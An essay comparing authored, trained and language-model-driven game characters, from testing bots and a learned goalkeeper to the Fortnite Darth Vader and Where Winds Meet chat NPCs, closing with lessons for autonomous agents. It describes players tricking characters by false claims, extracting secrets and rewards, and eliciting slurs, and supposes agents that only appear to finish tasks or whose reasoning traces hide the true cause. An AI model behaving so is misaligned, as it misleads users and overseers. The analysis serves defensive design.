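Large companies have used trained bots to test games for years, including King and, according to *A Survey of Video Game Testing*, Ubisoft. Language and vision models are newer to this work, and most public accounts of them come from people selling or promoting them. PlayGround.ru's *Square Enix доверила искусственному интеллекту тестирование игр* reports that the publisher Square Enix has begun using Google's Gemini to run test scenarios by watching the screen and operating a controller.

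Side, which has tested other studios' games for about 30 years, has agreed to pilot a tool from the Danish firm Modl.ai. A tester writes instructions in ordinary language, and an agent plays the game without access to the code, according to Expert Reviews' *Side and Modl.ai's partnership is about to change the QA game*. The tool shows the tester possible faults with a recording, and the tester decides whether to report them. The hardware maker Razer offers software that looks for animation and physics glitches in recorded play. Razer's agents that play games on their own were still in development in March 2026, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Razer reveals AI tools to speed up game development pipelines* (2026).

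None of these accounts reports how many faults the tools miss. In all of them, software plays the game and a person judges what it finds.

### Does cheaper testing favor emergence?

If software can easily find unforeseen behavior, the premise that such behavior is more trouble than it is worth becomes weaker, most clearly for faults that a simple check can recognize. Characters in a rule-based world act without a player, so a studio can leave the game running overnight and count the results. In the earlier example, where about six of 200 quest characters die in a month, a single unattended run would almost certainly reveal the problem.

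Someone still has to judge the results. If a night's testing produces 378 reports and each takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes 63 hours. At the rate in *GBQA*, two-thirds of that time would be spent on false alarms. The experts in *GBQA* agreed closely on what was a bug, but they would probably disagree more about whether a hungry guard should rob prisoners.

The existing experiments provide little evidence about such guards, because they concern walls, quests and puzzle levels and did not compare emergent characters with authored ones. Automated testing helps scripted scenes too, since a bot can try leaving the path at every step. Emergent behavior probably benefits more because it has more combinations to try, but nobody seems to have measured this.

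Fixing faults could also take more work than finding them. According to Bethesda, its testers found the dead skooma dealer before release, and designers then had to fix such cases one by one. A better testing bot would have done little to reduce that work.

Adams could have caught the cat deaths in *Dwarf Fortress* before any player lost a cat by running a hundred unattended settlements in the old version and a hundred in the new one, then comparing the causes of death. The comparison would also have turned up the dwarves who drank themselves to death, and Adams would have had to decide that he wanted those deaths in the game.

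## Why research and commercial practice diverge

Large studios use trained agents to test games but rarely let them control characters in the finished game. Defenders of authored behavior would say this follows from their five-step argument, because designers have to foresee and fix what characters do. Studios may also have unrelated reasons, such as slow processors, a shortage of people who can train a policy, or fear of losing money. If those are the real reasons, the preference for authored behavior should fade as those conditions change.

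### What each side gets credit for

*A Panorama of Artificial and Computational Intelligence in Games*, a 2015 survey by Yannakakis and Togelius, calls academic and commercial work "rather disjoint". They report that some developers privately describe academic research as "useless", while some academics dismiss commercial AI as "trivial" or even "cheating". They say the two groups diverge because researchers want general solutions to deep problems, while developers want something that works well enough and looks good to the player in one particular game.

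Researchers who train characters usually reward them for their score or survival time, which makes results easy to compare. Suppose one trained guard catches 95 percent of intruders and another catches 60 percent. Researchers would rank the first guard higher, but a designer who wants 40 percent of players to slip past would choose the second.

Competitions encourage researchers to focus on winning. A program with a simple planning method won the first Mario AI Competition, and the organizers then needed harder levels. Yannakakis and Togelius complain that later winners of several such contests are tailored so closely to one game that they do badly on slight variations of it. These programs therefore lack the generality researchers say they want.

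By 2015, researchers had already partly shifted their attention from winning to other problems. By the survey's preliminary count, more than 75 percent of papers at the field's two main conferences in 2005 were about characters' behavior or playing games well. By 2011, about 52 percent were about something else, such as generating levels. But *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still finds that most projects in its area measure success by how far software surpasses people.

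The two sides' working conditions differ roughly as follows.

| | Researchers | Studios |
|---|---|---|
| Success | A higher score or a new method | An experience players enjoy |
| Scope | Ideally many games | One game |
| The game itself | Stays fixed during the experiment | May change every day |
| Deadline | The next conference | A release date that marketing depends on |
| Occasional bad behavior | Lowers an average | Somebody has to fix it |

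Late changes are especially hard with learned characters. A designer can try nearly a hundred adjustments in a working day if each takes five minutes to test, but only about twenty in a month if each needs a night of training.

### Interviews with seventeen developers

In *It's Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time* (2020), Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann of Microsoft asked 17 people who create game characters what made their work difficult. Seven worked at big-budget studios, four at independent studios and six at industrial research labs. The researchers recorded more than 21 hours of interviews, labeled the difficulties people described and grouped the labels into themes.

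Seven participants stressed the designer's control over characters. One of them, a designer at a big-budget studio, worked with behavior trees, but the studio kept most of the logic inside blocks that only engineers could write. The designer could reorder the blocks but had to ask an engineer for almost anything else. An authored system can therefore leave a designer with little control if engineers write most of its logic.

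The engineers who used reinforcement learning had trouble getting it to work at all. One engineer's agent needed a few million samples of experience but collected only five a second. At that rate, three million samples take about a week. Big-budget games often could not run faster than normal speed, because the computers were too slow or the physics broke down. Unfinished games also had memory leaks and attacks that did not work, which could stop the training.

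The limited computing power of players' machines was another obstacle. One engineer had three milliseconds to choose actions for 24 opponents on seven-year-old hardware, or 0.125 milliseconds each. Another chose a scoring system over a neural network because of such limits.

Developers who wrote behavior by hand also had problems. One team put a huge monster on a map designed for small creatures, and it stood still because it couldn't reach the player. The programmers had to add a script that made it walk away to lure the player out. Another engineer recalled that a designer struggled with a scoring system until it became clear that the designer was trying to make it work like a script. Habit may therefore explain part of the preference for authored behavior.

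The study is good evidence that these obstacles exist, but not of how common they are. Jacob and colleagues recruited participants through *snowball sampling*, in which participants suggest others, so many may have come from the same professional circles. The lab employees built demonstrations rather than finished products. The researchers did not interview creative directors or business leaders, who would know more about how much risk a studio will accept.

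### Two designers and an imaginary tool

*Design-Driven Requirements for Computationally Co-Creative Game AI Design Tools* (Partlan, Kleinman and colleagues, 2021) examines what designers would want from software that helps them create characters. Only two designers took part, each with at least 11 years in game development or research. They met online for three one-hour sessions, in which they described their current work, imagined a better way of working and sketched a tool for it. Each then gave an individual interview. Their example was a stealth game in which a swarm of robots hunts the player.

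The researchers sorted the designers' remarks into 13 categories. One is "Designer has full control", meaning designers can inspect and edit every detail and the tool preserves their changes. Others include quick and reliable iteration, explaining a character's reasoning to both designer and player, and judging success by the player's experience. One designer wanted to define success "as being sometimes failing", so that players would feel they had a fair chance.

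These designers described themselves as editors. They did not want to write everything themselves, and they wanted the tool to suggest behaviors they had not thought of. One imagined settling the basics and then asking the software for variations. The other wanted to be able to "lock things down" once a behavior was right, so that players could predict it. They used "full control" to mean the final say over a character's behavior, wherever it came from.

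The study had only two participants, so it can show what designers might want but not what most of them want. The researchers had also introduced the participants to behavior trees and to a method for evolving the trees, which probably influenced their ideas. Two researchers labeled part of the material separately, and their agreement was 0.7 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The labeling is therefore fairly reliable, but this doesn't show whether a third designer would have agreed with the first two.

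### How to tell the explanations apart

Studios may prefer authored behavior because their designers need it, because the studios lack processing power and skilled staff, or because a failed experiment could ruin an expensive game. All three could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

| Why studios author behavior | What they should do as conditions change |
|---|---|
| Designers need control | Keep authoring decisions even with trained staff and fast processors, unless designers can correct a learned character easily |
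| Processors and skills fall short | Adopt learning once they have both, even if correction stays difficult |
| Failure costs too much | Adopt learning first in cheap games, or where the old system can serve as a fallback |

A direct test would be to offer several teams a learned character that plays as well as their authored one, runs fast enough and comes with experts to maintain it. Correcting its behavior would take minutes for half the teams and a night for the others. If both halves adopted it equally often, the need for control would not explain much. If neither half adopted it, even though they could fall back on the authored character, habit would be a likely reason. Nobody seems to have run this test, but two recent games provide some evidence.

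### A goalkeeper that learned where to stand

In the football game *EA SPORTS FC 25*, a large state machine controlled where the goalkeeper stood. Its sudden switches between states looked unnatural, and developers found it hard to maintain. In *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to position the goalkeeper instead. They work for Electronic Arts, the game's publisher, which adopted their method in the next release of the series.

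A professional goalkeeper helped choose training situations and describe good play. Training rewarded the policy for saves and, to a lesser extent, for staying near the middle line, and penalized it for restless movement. Without that penalty, the policy could have saved more shots by running constantly, since the simulated goalkeeper never tires.

The learned goalkeeper succeeded on about 73 percent of 2,000 test shots not used in training, and the authored one on about 66 percent. One experienced player, who didn't know which goalkeeper he was facing, called the learned one "much more realistic". He scored in 25 percent of short games against it and 29 percent against the authored one, but he played at most 400 games against each, so that difference could be chance.

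For the argument about control, the repairs matter more than the saves. When experts found a situation that the goalkeeper handled badly, the team followed these steps:

1. Build a training scenario from that situation alone.
2. Start a new network and train it on equal shares of old experience and new attempts at the scenario.
3. Add the new experience to the old before making the next repair.

Each repair took three to six hours. The team made three in a row, with these success rates.

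| Situation | Before | After repair 1 | After repair 2 | After repair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First failure | 28.4% | 77.6% | 70.4% | 69.0% |
| Second failure | 13.8% | 0.1% | 60.4% | 49.2% |
| Third failure | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.0% |
| Final training phase | 90.0% | 88.0% | 88.4% | 88.6% |

The first repair to the learned goalkeeper helped in the situation it targeted but made the second situation almost hopeless. Later repairs also undid part of the earlier gains. Developers can therefore repair the goalkeeper but not tune it, because no single change has a known, local effect. The studio keeps 344 tests written by experts to catch such side effects. The learned goalkeeper passed 91.5 percent of them and the authored one passed 94 percent, although developers had written the original tests for the authored goalkeeper.

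*Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by the same group, describes the practical limits. The goalkeeper had 200 microseconds for each decision, including reading the game state. A network with about 300,000 parameters took 170 microseconds on the slowest machine the group tested. At that speed, 24 opponents would need about 4.1 milliseconds, but Jacob's engineer had only three milliseconds. Processing time is therefore less of an obstacle for one goalkeeper than for a large group of characters.

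This case counts against the idea that commercial characters must be authored throughout, and it is consistent with all three explanations. Electronic Arts had its own researchers, a network small enough to run on a console, a way for experts to correct the policy, and the old goalkeeper AI to fall back on. It replaced only the goalkeeper's positioning and left the other decisions to the existing system.

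### Robots that learned to walk

Players of *Arc Raiders* suspected its robots were studying them. In PC Gamer's *Congrats, you played yourself, Arc Raiders' machines aren't actually learning*, design director Virgil Watkins attributes the robots' clever behavior to the developers: "That's just us in the way we author them." Gfinity Esports' *ARC Raiders' AI Isn't Tracking Your Playstyle, Despite What Players Think* adds that the behavior developers author includes the robots' targeting and tactics.

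Embark clearly has people who can train a policy. *Learning to Move* (Singh-Blom, 2026) describes how the studio taught its robots to walk. A lack of skill is therefore a poor explanation for why its designers still author the fighting by hand.

Embark may have written the tactics by hand only because nobody knew how to write a reward for them, so its choice doesn't prove that the designers preferred control. Walking is easier to reward than fighting because software can measure whether a robot has fallen over, but not whether an ambush was exciting. Dill raised the same difficulty about designers' goals in general. Testing whether Embark's designers preferred control would require giving them a good way to express what they want and seeing whether they still wrote the tactics by hand.

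The evidence for the risk explanation is weaker. Jacob and colleagues mention *Source of Madness*, a small independent studio's game with learned creatures, which fits the explanation. But the goalkeeper paper lists learned agents in *Gran Turismo*, *Naruto Mobile* and *Arena Breakout*, which are not small productions. Studio heads do have reasons to be careful. In a GDC (2026) survey of more than 2,300 game professionals, half said their current or most recent employer had laid people off in the past year. The survey didn't cover whether layoffs made anyone avoid learned characters.

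### Attitudes and research in 2025 and 2026

GDC's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026) shows that opinion has turned against generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. The share of survey respondents who thought it was harming the industry rose from 18 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025 and 52 percent in 2026. Among respondents in game design and narrative, the 2026 figure was 63 percent. About 36 percent of all respondents used generative AI tools at work, but only 5 percent of those users, or fewer than 2 percent of all respondents, applied them to features that players see.

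These figures are weak evidence about trained goalkeepers, because the questions were about generative AI. But they suggest another reason for refusing a technology. In written answers, which GDC analyzed with its own AI tool, the main objections were to the sources of training data, energy use and job losses. A developer with those objections might reject a learned character even if designers could control it perfectly.

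Some researchers have made designer control their goal. *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025) uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite an agent's reward until the agent behaves as the designer specified. The multi-agent review calls for "designer centric" reinforcement learning and recommends two existing techniques.

In *preference learning*, a person watches two recordings and picks the better one. Software learns a score for behavior from many such choices, then trains the agent to raise it. In the usual formula, the probability of choosing recording A over B is 1/(1 + *e*^−(*a* − *b*)), where *a* and *b* are their scores. If A scores two points higher, that probability is about 88 percent. This method suits goals such as "a tense chase", which a designer can recognize but not define.

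*Potential-based reward shaping* adds a bonus for reaching promising situations and takes it back when the agent leaves them. A guard might gain five points for approaching an alarm and lose them for walking away. This can speed up training, but because the bonuses cancel out, it doesn't change which behavior is best overall. It is therefore more useful to a designer who wants faster training than to one who wants the guard to behave differently.

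Sestini and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no tool that lets designers shape the style of a learned character in a commercial production. No one had established whether designers should teach by demonstrating, comparing recordings or setting rewards. A professional told the goalkeeper's makers how a keeper moves, but they still had to translate his advice into numbers.

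## Characters driven by language models

The makers of the learned goalkeeper had to translate a professional's advice into numbers. With a *language model*, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, a designer can describe a character in ordinary sentences instead. The character can answer anything a player types or says. But the model generates most of the character's lines, and nobody at the studio reads those lines before the player does.

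### From a remark to an action

Suppose a player types to the prison guard, "The warden sent me. Open the gate." The software then takes these steps:

1. It starts with a *persona prompt*, in which the designer has described the guard as gruff, loyal to the warden and sparing with words.
2. It adds facts from the game. It is midnight, the gate is locked, and the player is wearing prisoner's clothes.
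3. It adds the guard's most useful memories, such as catching this player with a stolen key.
4. It adds the player's remark and sends the whole text to the language model, which generates a reply.
5. It displays or voices the reply. If the reply contains a command such as "raise alarm", the game carries it out.

Many characters lack some of these parts. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 studies of characters driven by language models and of similar agents in virtual worlds. Of these studies, 69 percent gave the model facts about the world and 60 percent gave it the recent conversation, but only 31 percent stored long-term memories. In 15 studies the model only talked, and in another 15 it also issued actions.

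A character soon has more memories than fit into a prompt, so the software has to choose among them. *Generative Agents*, a 2023 study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, introduced the best-known method, which scores each memory for recency, importance and relevance to the current situation, then adds the scores. If each score runs from 0 to 1, the guard's three-day-old memory of the stolen key might get 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, a total of 2.4. The memory of the soup the guard ate an hour ago might get 1.0, 0.1 and 0.1, a total of 1.2, so the memory of the key goes into the prompt first.

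Park's team put 25 characters in a small simulated town and made one want to hold a Valentine's Day party. The characters passed the invitation on, and several turned up. According to Mian and colleagues, the full system produced more believable behavior than either versions with parts removed or human crowdworkers writing in the characters' place. But the town mostly ran without a player, so the study couldn't show whether it would be fun to play in.

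The experimental game in *The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how text can affect the rules of a game. The player tries to befriend a student. The model is prompted to return a reply of up to 150 characters and a number for how much the student's liking for the player changes, both in *JSON*, a text format with named fields that other software can read. Liking starts at 20, and at 100 the student agrees to become the player's partner on later projects. The prompt gives a suggested range of −5 to 15 for each change, so winning the student over should take at least six remarks. But the prompt can't enforce this range. If the model returned 80 after the first remark, the student would agree at once, unless the game's code blocked numbers above 15.

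Slow responses limit what these characters can do. In the few studies that measured response time, large models on remote servers took roughly 2.6 to 15 seconds. A player may wait that long for a shopkeeper's answer, but a soldier has to react to a grenade much sooner.

### Instructions instead of lines

A designer who writes a line of dialogue knows what the character will say, but one who writes a persona prompt such as "You are gruff but fair" knows only roughly, because the model fills in the rest from its training. Mian and colleagues mention a study in which short descriptions of a character's personality could not cover every situation, and the model filled the gaps with unintended violence. They also warn that a small change in the input can alter a reply even with deliberate randomness turned off. A persona prompt is therefore easy to edit but, like the learned goalkeeper, not tunable.

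The model receives both the designer's instructions and the player's words as text, and only its training makes it treat them differently. If a player types, "The warden died this morning, and I'm his replacement," the model may act on that claim instead of the designer's description of the warden. Players can try to exploit the character just by asserting something, whereas older exploits required finding an action the game's rules allowed, such as lowering a bucket over a shopkeeper's head.

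If a studio rents its model from another company, the character can change when that company updates or retires the model, even if the studio has not changed the game. Two of the research systems in the review depend on model versions that are no longer available.

### Darth Vader in *Fortnite*

On May 16, 2025, Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader, the *Star Wars* villain, to its shooter *Fortnite*. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated his words, and an ElevenLabs model converted them to speech in the voice of James Earl Jones, who had died the year before. Jones's family had approved and, according to PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025), hoped it would let fans of all ages go on enjoying the character.

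Vader was swearing the same day. Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* reports that when one player cursed at him, he cursed back. Epic said it had pushed a fix within 30 minutes, according to GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*. In another clip, he appeared to say an anti-gay slur. Epic said he was responding to a player's prompt about "carcinogens" and that it had fixed this too.

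Epic told Game File that it had released Vader with instructions and filters to block replies that broke its rules or might harm players. Somebody who examined the game's code found bans on subjects including sex, politics and negative body image. Children could talk to Vader only if a parent switched him on. If a player kept trying to make him break the rules, he left the squad, and the player couldn't recruit him again that session.

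Having Vader leave is good design because it suits a proud villain and limits how many times one person can try, but it does much less against a crowd. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of working and Vader leaves after five, a single player succeeds about 5 percent of the time. Among 100,000 players, nearly 5,000 would succeed and have a clip to post.

Vader could also cause trouble without breaking any rule, for example by criticizing a sponsor's product, which a writer would have known to avoid. In one clip, he stood near an officially licensed Jeep and asked whether the player found it uninspiring. When the player said yes, Vader replied that he saw little purpose in it either.

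On May 19, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labor practice charge against an Epic subsidiary. According to *SAG-AFTRA Strikes Back* (2025), by the law firm Proskauer, the union objected to the process rather than the technology, alleging that the company had introduced generated voices without notifying the union or bargaining with it.

### The chat characters of *Where Winds Meet*

Caixin's *Game Developer NetEase Teases Chatbot-Generated Dialogue for Mobile Release* (2023) reported that the Chinese company NetEase announced generated dialogue for the mobile version of *Justice Online*, a martial arts game, in February 2023. *Where Winds Meet*, a role-playing game set in tenth-century China that NetEase publishes, made characters driven by language models famous. It came out in China in December 2024 and in other countries in November 2025. Players can befriend many of its minor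 characters by typing or speaking to them.

Players soon convinced these characters of things that had never happened. One player persuaded a character that he was going to be a father, according to the headline of PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs*. Kotaku quotes a conversation in which the player typed stage directions in parentheses, and the character responded as though they described real events. The model could not check these claims because the conversation was its main evidence of what was happening.

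Other mistakes came from the model's training. Gamepressure describes a character who recommended ketchup with a dish, although the game is set in China centuries before ketchup was available there. When the player then tried to make the character abandon the historical setting altogether, the developers' restrictions prevented it.

The most serious loophole for a designer involved rewards. GosuGamers' *Where Winds Meet players outsmart AI NPCs to easily get sidequest rewards* reports that players who hadn't done a quest could coax the characters into giving them its reward. A designer can close this kind of loophole by having the game check its own record of the quest before releasing the reward. The character could still thank the player for a rescue that never took place, but the game would withhold the reward.

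The studio behind *Where Winds Meet* had already limited the damage its chat characters could do. According to GamingBolt's *What’s the Deal With Where Winds Meet’s NPC Chatbots?*, they don't replace the main story or its cast and don't affect the game's lore. It is funny when a minor character believes he is dead, but the same belief in a central character could stop the plot.

Reviewers disagreed about the chatbot characters. Wccftech's *Where Winds Meet AI Chatbot NPCs Are Unironically The Game’s Best Feature* (2025) praised the conversations as hilarious. PCGamesN's *Wuxia action RPG Where Winds Meet rockets up the Steam charts* found them fun in practice but disappointing to see, and credited the game's improving ratings to its combat and the look of its world. NetEase later claimed a total of more than 100 million players, though Inven Global's *'Where Winds Meet' Surpasses 100 Million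 Players Worldwide* notes that the company didn't explain how it counted them. Even if the number is right, it doesn't show that people came to talk to the characters.

### Prototypes and tools

Ubisoft presented its talking characters as experiments. In March 2024 it showed its NEO NPCs, for which a writer created each character's history and personality and a language model generated the dialogue. In November 2025 it showed *Teammates*, a shooter in which the player directs squadmates by voice. Nvidia sells ACE, a set of tools for such characters. Krafton's life simulation *inZOI*, which entered early access in March 2025, uses ACE to run a small language model on the player's own computer. The model influences what characters decide to do.

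In 2026, Studio Atelico opened early access to an engine that gives characters memories and motives and runs on players' own machines. In its demonstration, a shopkeeper raises the price of a sword because he remembers that the player offered more for it the day before. Creative Bloq's *New AI game engine wants NPCs to remember what you did* notes that the announcement names no game that uses the engine, and that it is unclear how much control developers have over what characters say. The article also describes a hypothetical case in which the shopkeeper keeps raising the price until the player can't afford the sword and so can't save the kingdom.

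Some publishers don't want to take the risk. In GamesRadar+'s *The backlash against gen AI in video games* (2026), games lawyer Haley MacClean says that publishing contracts now include clauses forbidding generative AI. The clauses respond mainly to disputes over generated art and voices, but a broad ban would cover characters too. By contrast, a NetEase representative denied reports that the company had banned the technology, according to FRVR's *NetEase Games has not banned Generative AI for developers, despite reports*.

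### What each safeguard guarantees

Developers have many ways to restrain a generated character. Most only make certain outcomes less likely, but a few make them impossible.

The firmest control is a *fixed list of actions*. If the prison guard can only talk, salute and raise the alarm, no argument will make him open the gate. If "open gate" is on the list, a player may talk him into it, so the designer should add a condition in code, such as requiring a pass. The list doesn't limit what the guard says, so he may still promise to open a gate that he can't. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes the same fault in generated stories, where a clue can sound right but refer to a place the player cannot reach.

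A fixed list of actions also limits what can happen in a story. *STORY2GAME* (2025) instead has a model write the story first, then builds the game's actions to fit it. More can happen in the story, but the designer no longer knows in advance what the game allows.

*Structured output* requires a model's reply to follow a set format. Software can enforce the format during generation by blocking any word that would break it, so that the "action" field always holds a name from the list of allowed actions. The reply may still not make sense. In the review by Mian and colleagues, 33 of 42 studies used structured output, but only two constrained the generation itself as a safety measure. *Cracking Aegis* (2025), a text adventure about privacy, uses JSON replies to change scenes and reveal clues. Its developers revised the prompt repeatedly but couldn't remove all the randomness.

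*Output filters* check each reply before the player hears it. Mian and colleagues imagine a game with a million daily players who each have 50 exchanges with its characters, for a total of 50 million replies a day. If one reply in 100,000 is unacceptable and a filter catches 99 percent of those, five still get through every day. A stricter filter would catch more unacceptable replies but also block more harmless ones.

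Designers can also write the story's turning points and let the model supply the wording. In *Elsewise* (2026), an author writes rules that pair a condition with an effect, and a model acting as game master steers the story toward the effect when the condition holds. Suppose a rule has the guard confess once the player has earned his trust. *Elsewise* also uses a model to judge whether the player has earned it, so a persuasive player may get the confession early. If the rule depended on something the code can check, such as whether the player has returned the guard's ring, the confession could not come early unless the model revealed it unprompted.

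A studio can also generate the lines before release. Mian and colleagues describe a system called BPST, whose model writes several versions of each line in different tones. People approve the versions, and during play a simple algorithm picks the one that suits the player. This prevents the character from saying anything unapproved, but also from responding to unexpected remarks.

The last method is to train a small model on one role. Andreasen and Esterle (2025), in *Fixed-Persona SLMs with Modular Memory*, trained three small models to play a merchant who knows his trade and declines to discuss anything else. They wrote a few exchanges by hand, used a model to generate more like them, and reviewed the results. Another language model judged 100 answers from each version. The best version, built on a model with about seven billion parameters, got 93 percent right, while versions of the smallest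 model got 9 and 16 percent. Training on more generated examples made the merchants worse, perhaps because those examples were lower in quality.

Even if 93 percent of his answers are correct, the merchant has a 77 percent chance of getting at least one wrong in a conversation of 20 questions, assuming errors are independent. On an older gaming computer, he took 5.5 seconds on average to finish an answer, though the first words came almost immediately.

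| Safeguard | What it makes impossible | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of actions | Any action not on the list | A listed action at the wrong time, or a false promise |
| Enforced output format | Replies the game can't read | A valid reply that makes no sense |
| Leaving a fact out of the input | Repeating that fact, except by guessing or from training | An invented fact in its place |
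| Output filter | Only exact words on a blocklist | The same idea in other words |
| Authored story states | Game events out of order, if code checks the conditions | Wrong or revealing wording |
| Lines approved before release | Any unapproved line | An approved line that doesn't fit |
| Small model trained on one role | Nothing | Errors, though perhaps fewer |

### Characters who know too much

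*Halo*'s developers limited what each enemy knew by giving it its own sight and hearing. Language models have trouble with such limits because they usually receive the state of the whole scene, including things their characters could not have noticed. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether characters keep to what they could know. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. A companion then asks the character, who doesn't understand Spanish, what the mechanics said.

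Each of the 480 scenes had a twin that differed only in the hidden object and place. Zhang counted how often replies mentioned the hidden fact and subtracted how often they mentioned the twin's fact, to correct for lucky guesses. A score of 100 points means the character always reveals the hidden fact.

Across 11 models that anyone can download, characters scored 67 points for speech in a language they didn't know and 72 points for speech they couldn't hear. Most models answered correctly when Zhang asked separately what the character could perceive. Some replies were contradictory. One character said he couldn't understand a word and then mentioned the parking lot.

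The leaks affected actions too. When characters chose between two places to search, changing a fact they had no access to shifted their choices by 49 to 63 percentage points. In a stealth game, a guard with this flaw could walk straight to the player's hiding place without any evidence that the player was there.

Commercial models did much better. Five of the six that Zhang tested scored 9 points or less, and the sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored up to 36. But good behavior could depend on seemingly unimportant details of the prompt. Google's Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene information. A studio that reformats a character's prompt after testing should therefore test the character again.

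Telling the model plainly that the character didn't speak the language lowered the score by 33 points on average, but most of the downloadable models still leaked often. Giving the model only what the character could observe lowered the score to zero. In this version, a private action became something like "Alex appears to put something away", and characters still reported what they were allowed to know. This works only if the game correctly records who saw and heard what. Zhang's scenes were also short, with one hidden fact each.

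A character's own secret is harder to leave out of the prompt, because it may explain how he behaves. In *Tricking LLM-Based NPCs into Spilling Secrets*, Shiomi, Lian and colleagues (2025) told a small model to hide a nobleman's ties to a secret society, then tried 30 remarks meant to draw them out. They counted three replies as leaks, although in two of them he mentions the society without admitting any tie to it. Even with a 10 percent chance per attempt, a player who tried seven times would be more likely than not to succeed. A designer can avoid this by adding the secret to the prompt only when the story reaches the point where the nobleman may confess.

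### Whether players enjoy the freedom

Hsu and colleagues randomly assigned 130 people to two versions of their game about organizing a campus festival. In one, players typed freely to characters that ran on GPT-4.1-mini. In the other, they chose from menus and got prewritten replies. Both versions had the same seven tasks, including chatting, finding a lost key and negotiating a budget.

| Average rating after the game | Language model | Menus and written lines |
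|---|---|---|
| Overall experience | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Feeling of autonomy | 5.74 | 5.07 |
| Ease of use | 5.41 | 6.10 |
| Trust | 5.47 | 5.85 |
| Uncertainty about responses | 4.17 | 3.46 |

The difference in overall experience could have been due to chance, but the other four differences were statistically significant. Players felt freer with the language model but found it harder to use and trusted it less. It also took more mental effort in every task, most of all in designing a promotional picture, where players typed a description instead of choosing from a menu.

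The experiment doesn't show how much of this is due to the language model, because the two versions differed both in how players spoke and in how characters answered. Much of the extra effort probably came from typing. A third version, in which players chose from menus and the model generated the replies, would help separate these two effects.

Players' comments suggest that the right method depends on the task. Those who had typed freely most often said that free typing was best for casual chat and making friends, and least suited to moving boxes together, mainly because a few commands were enough for that task. *Where Winds Meet* also uses its chat characters largely for casual conversation and making friends.

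### Authorship and conversation

Writers and designers who object to these characters say that a story depends on choosing what people say and when. *WhatELSE* (2025), a paper on tools for interactive stories, reports that lack of control remains a major obstacle for authors who want to use language models. It says simulated characters make the problem worse, and compares getting a story out of them to herding cats. When a generated character says a weak line, the author can't rewrite the line itself and has to revise the character's description, which may produce another weak line.

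Developers who favor language models point out that no script can cover a real conversation. If a player chooses from three remarks at each of 20 turns, about 3.5 billion conversations are possible, and free typing allows even more. The Walt Disney Company said Vader let fans interact with the character in a way that would not otherwise have been possible. Some players value this kind of interaction. One wrote of *Where Winds Meet*, "I never thought I'd enjoy giving life advice to AI bots."

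The number of possible conversations is a weak argument for generated speech, since most of them would be dull. The case for generated speech is strongest when the player wants to say something particular and the exact reply doesn't matter, and weakest when the plot depends on a single line.

These characters still fit the first two premises of the argument for authored behavior, that characters exist for the player's experience and that this experience depends on what the player perceives. They are hardest to reconcile with the third, that a designer must be able to foresee, adjust and repair what a character does. Epic could not foresee what Vader would say and could adjust him only indirectly, though by its own account it repaired him within half an hour. Many designers could probably accept this for a shopkeeper's small talk, but a repair comes too late for a remark that players have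 already recorded and shared.

These characters also cast doubt on the fourth premise, that unforeseen behavior does more harm than good, because unforeseen replies are what the studio is offering. The evidence so far is mixed. Hsu's players gained autonomy without enjoying the game more overall, while failed conversations in *Where Winds Meet* drew laughter and free publicity. The studio could tolerate those mistakes because it had kept the characters from changing the main story.

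## Whether the lesson applies to capable autonomous agents

The chat characters of *Where Winds Meet* couldn't change the main story, but an agent that repairs software or issues refunds is meant to change things. It works in the same loop as a game character, except that it gets its facts from files, web pages and error messages, and its actions may be edits, payments and emails. A language model usually chooses the actions.

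Game developers argued for authored behavior with game characters in mind, not capable autonomous agents. Whether their conclusion is good advice for these agents depends on how many of the developers' premises remain true when there is no player.

### Working for results

People buy a coding agent for the work it produces, not for the experience of watching it. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes how Jarred Sumner used agents to port Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. The new version had about 750,000 lines, took eleven days from first commit to merge, and passed 99.8 percent of the existing tests. Anthropic was advertising its own product, and the new version was not yet in production. But anyone who doubted the result would examine the program itself, not how clever the agents seemed while writing it.

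The premise that a character exists for someone's experience rather than to win therefore fails for most agents. Deliberate weakness can improve a snooker opponent, but it is a defect in an agent that files tax returns. There are exceptions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a brainstorming tool would serve its purpose poorly if it produced the same ideas every time.

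### Seeming right

Game developers can ignore whatever the player won't perceive. The same approach is dangerous for autonomous agents, because an agent that only appears to have done its job has failed, and the people relying on it may not find out for months.

Suppose an agent gets 10 of 100 tasks wrong. If it marks 15 tasks as doubtful and those include all 10 errors, the user only has to check those 15. If it reports every task with the same confidence, the user has to check all 100 or accept the 10 errors.

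Users also read what an agent writes about its own decisions. Many language models work through a problem in writing before acting, producing a *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought. Like a bark, a trace can explain an action without reporting its cause. A soldier's line in *F.E.A.R.* came too late to influence his action, but a trace can affect a model's decision because it becomes part of the input from which the model produces the action. The trace may still leave out something that mattered to the decision.

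Developers can test a trace the way they would test a bark, by changing only the stated cause. Suppose a company tells an agent to delete accounts that nobody has used for two years, and the agent writes that it is deleting one because the last login was in 2021. The developer changes that date to last week and reruns the agent several times, because its output varies. If the agent still deletes the account, the date wasn't the reason.

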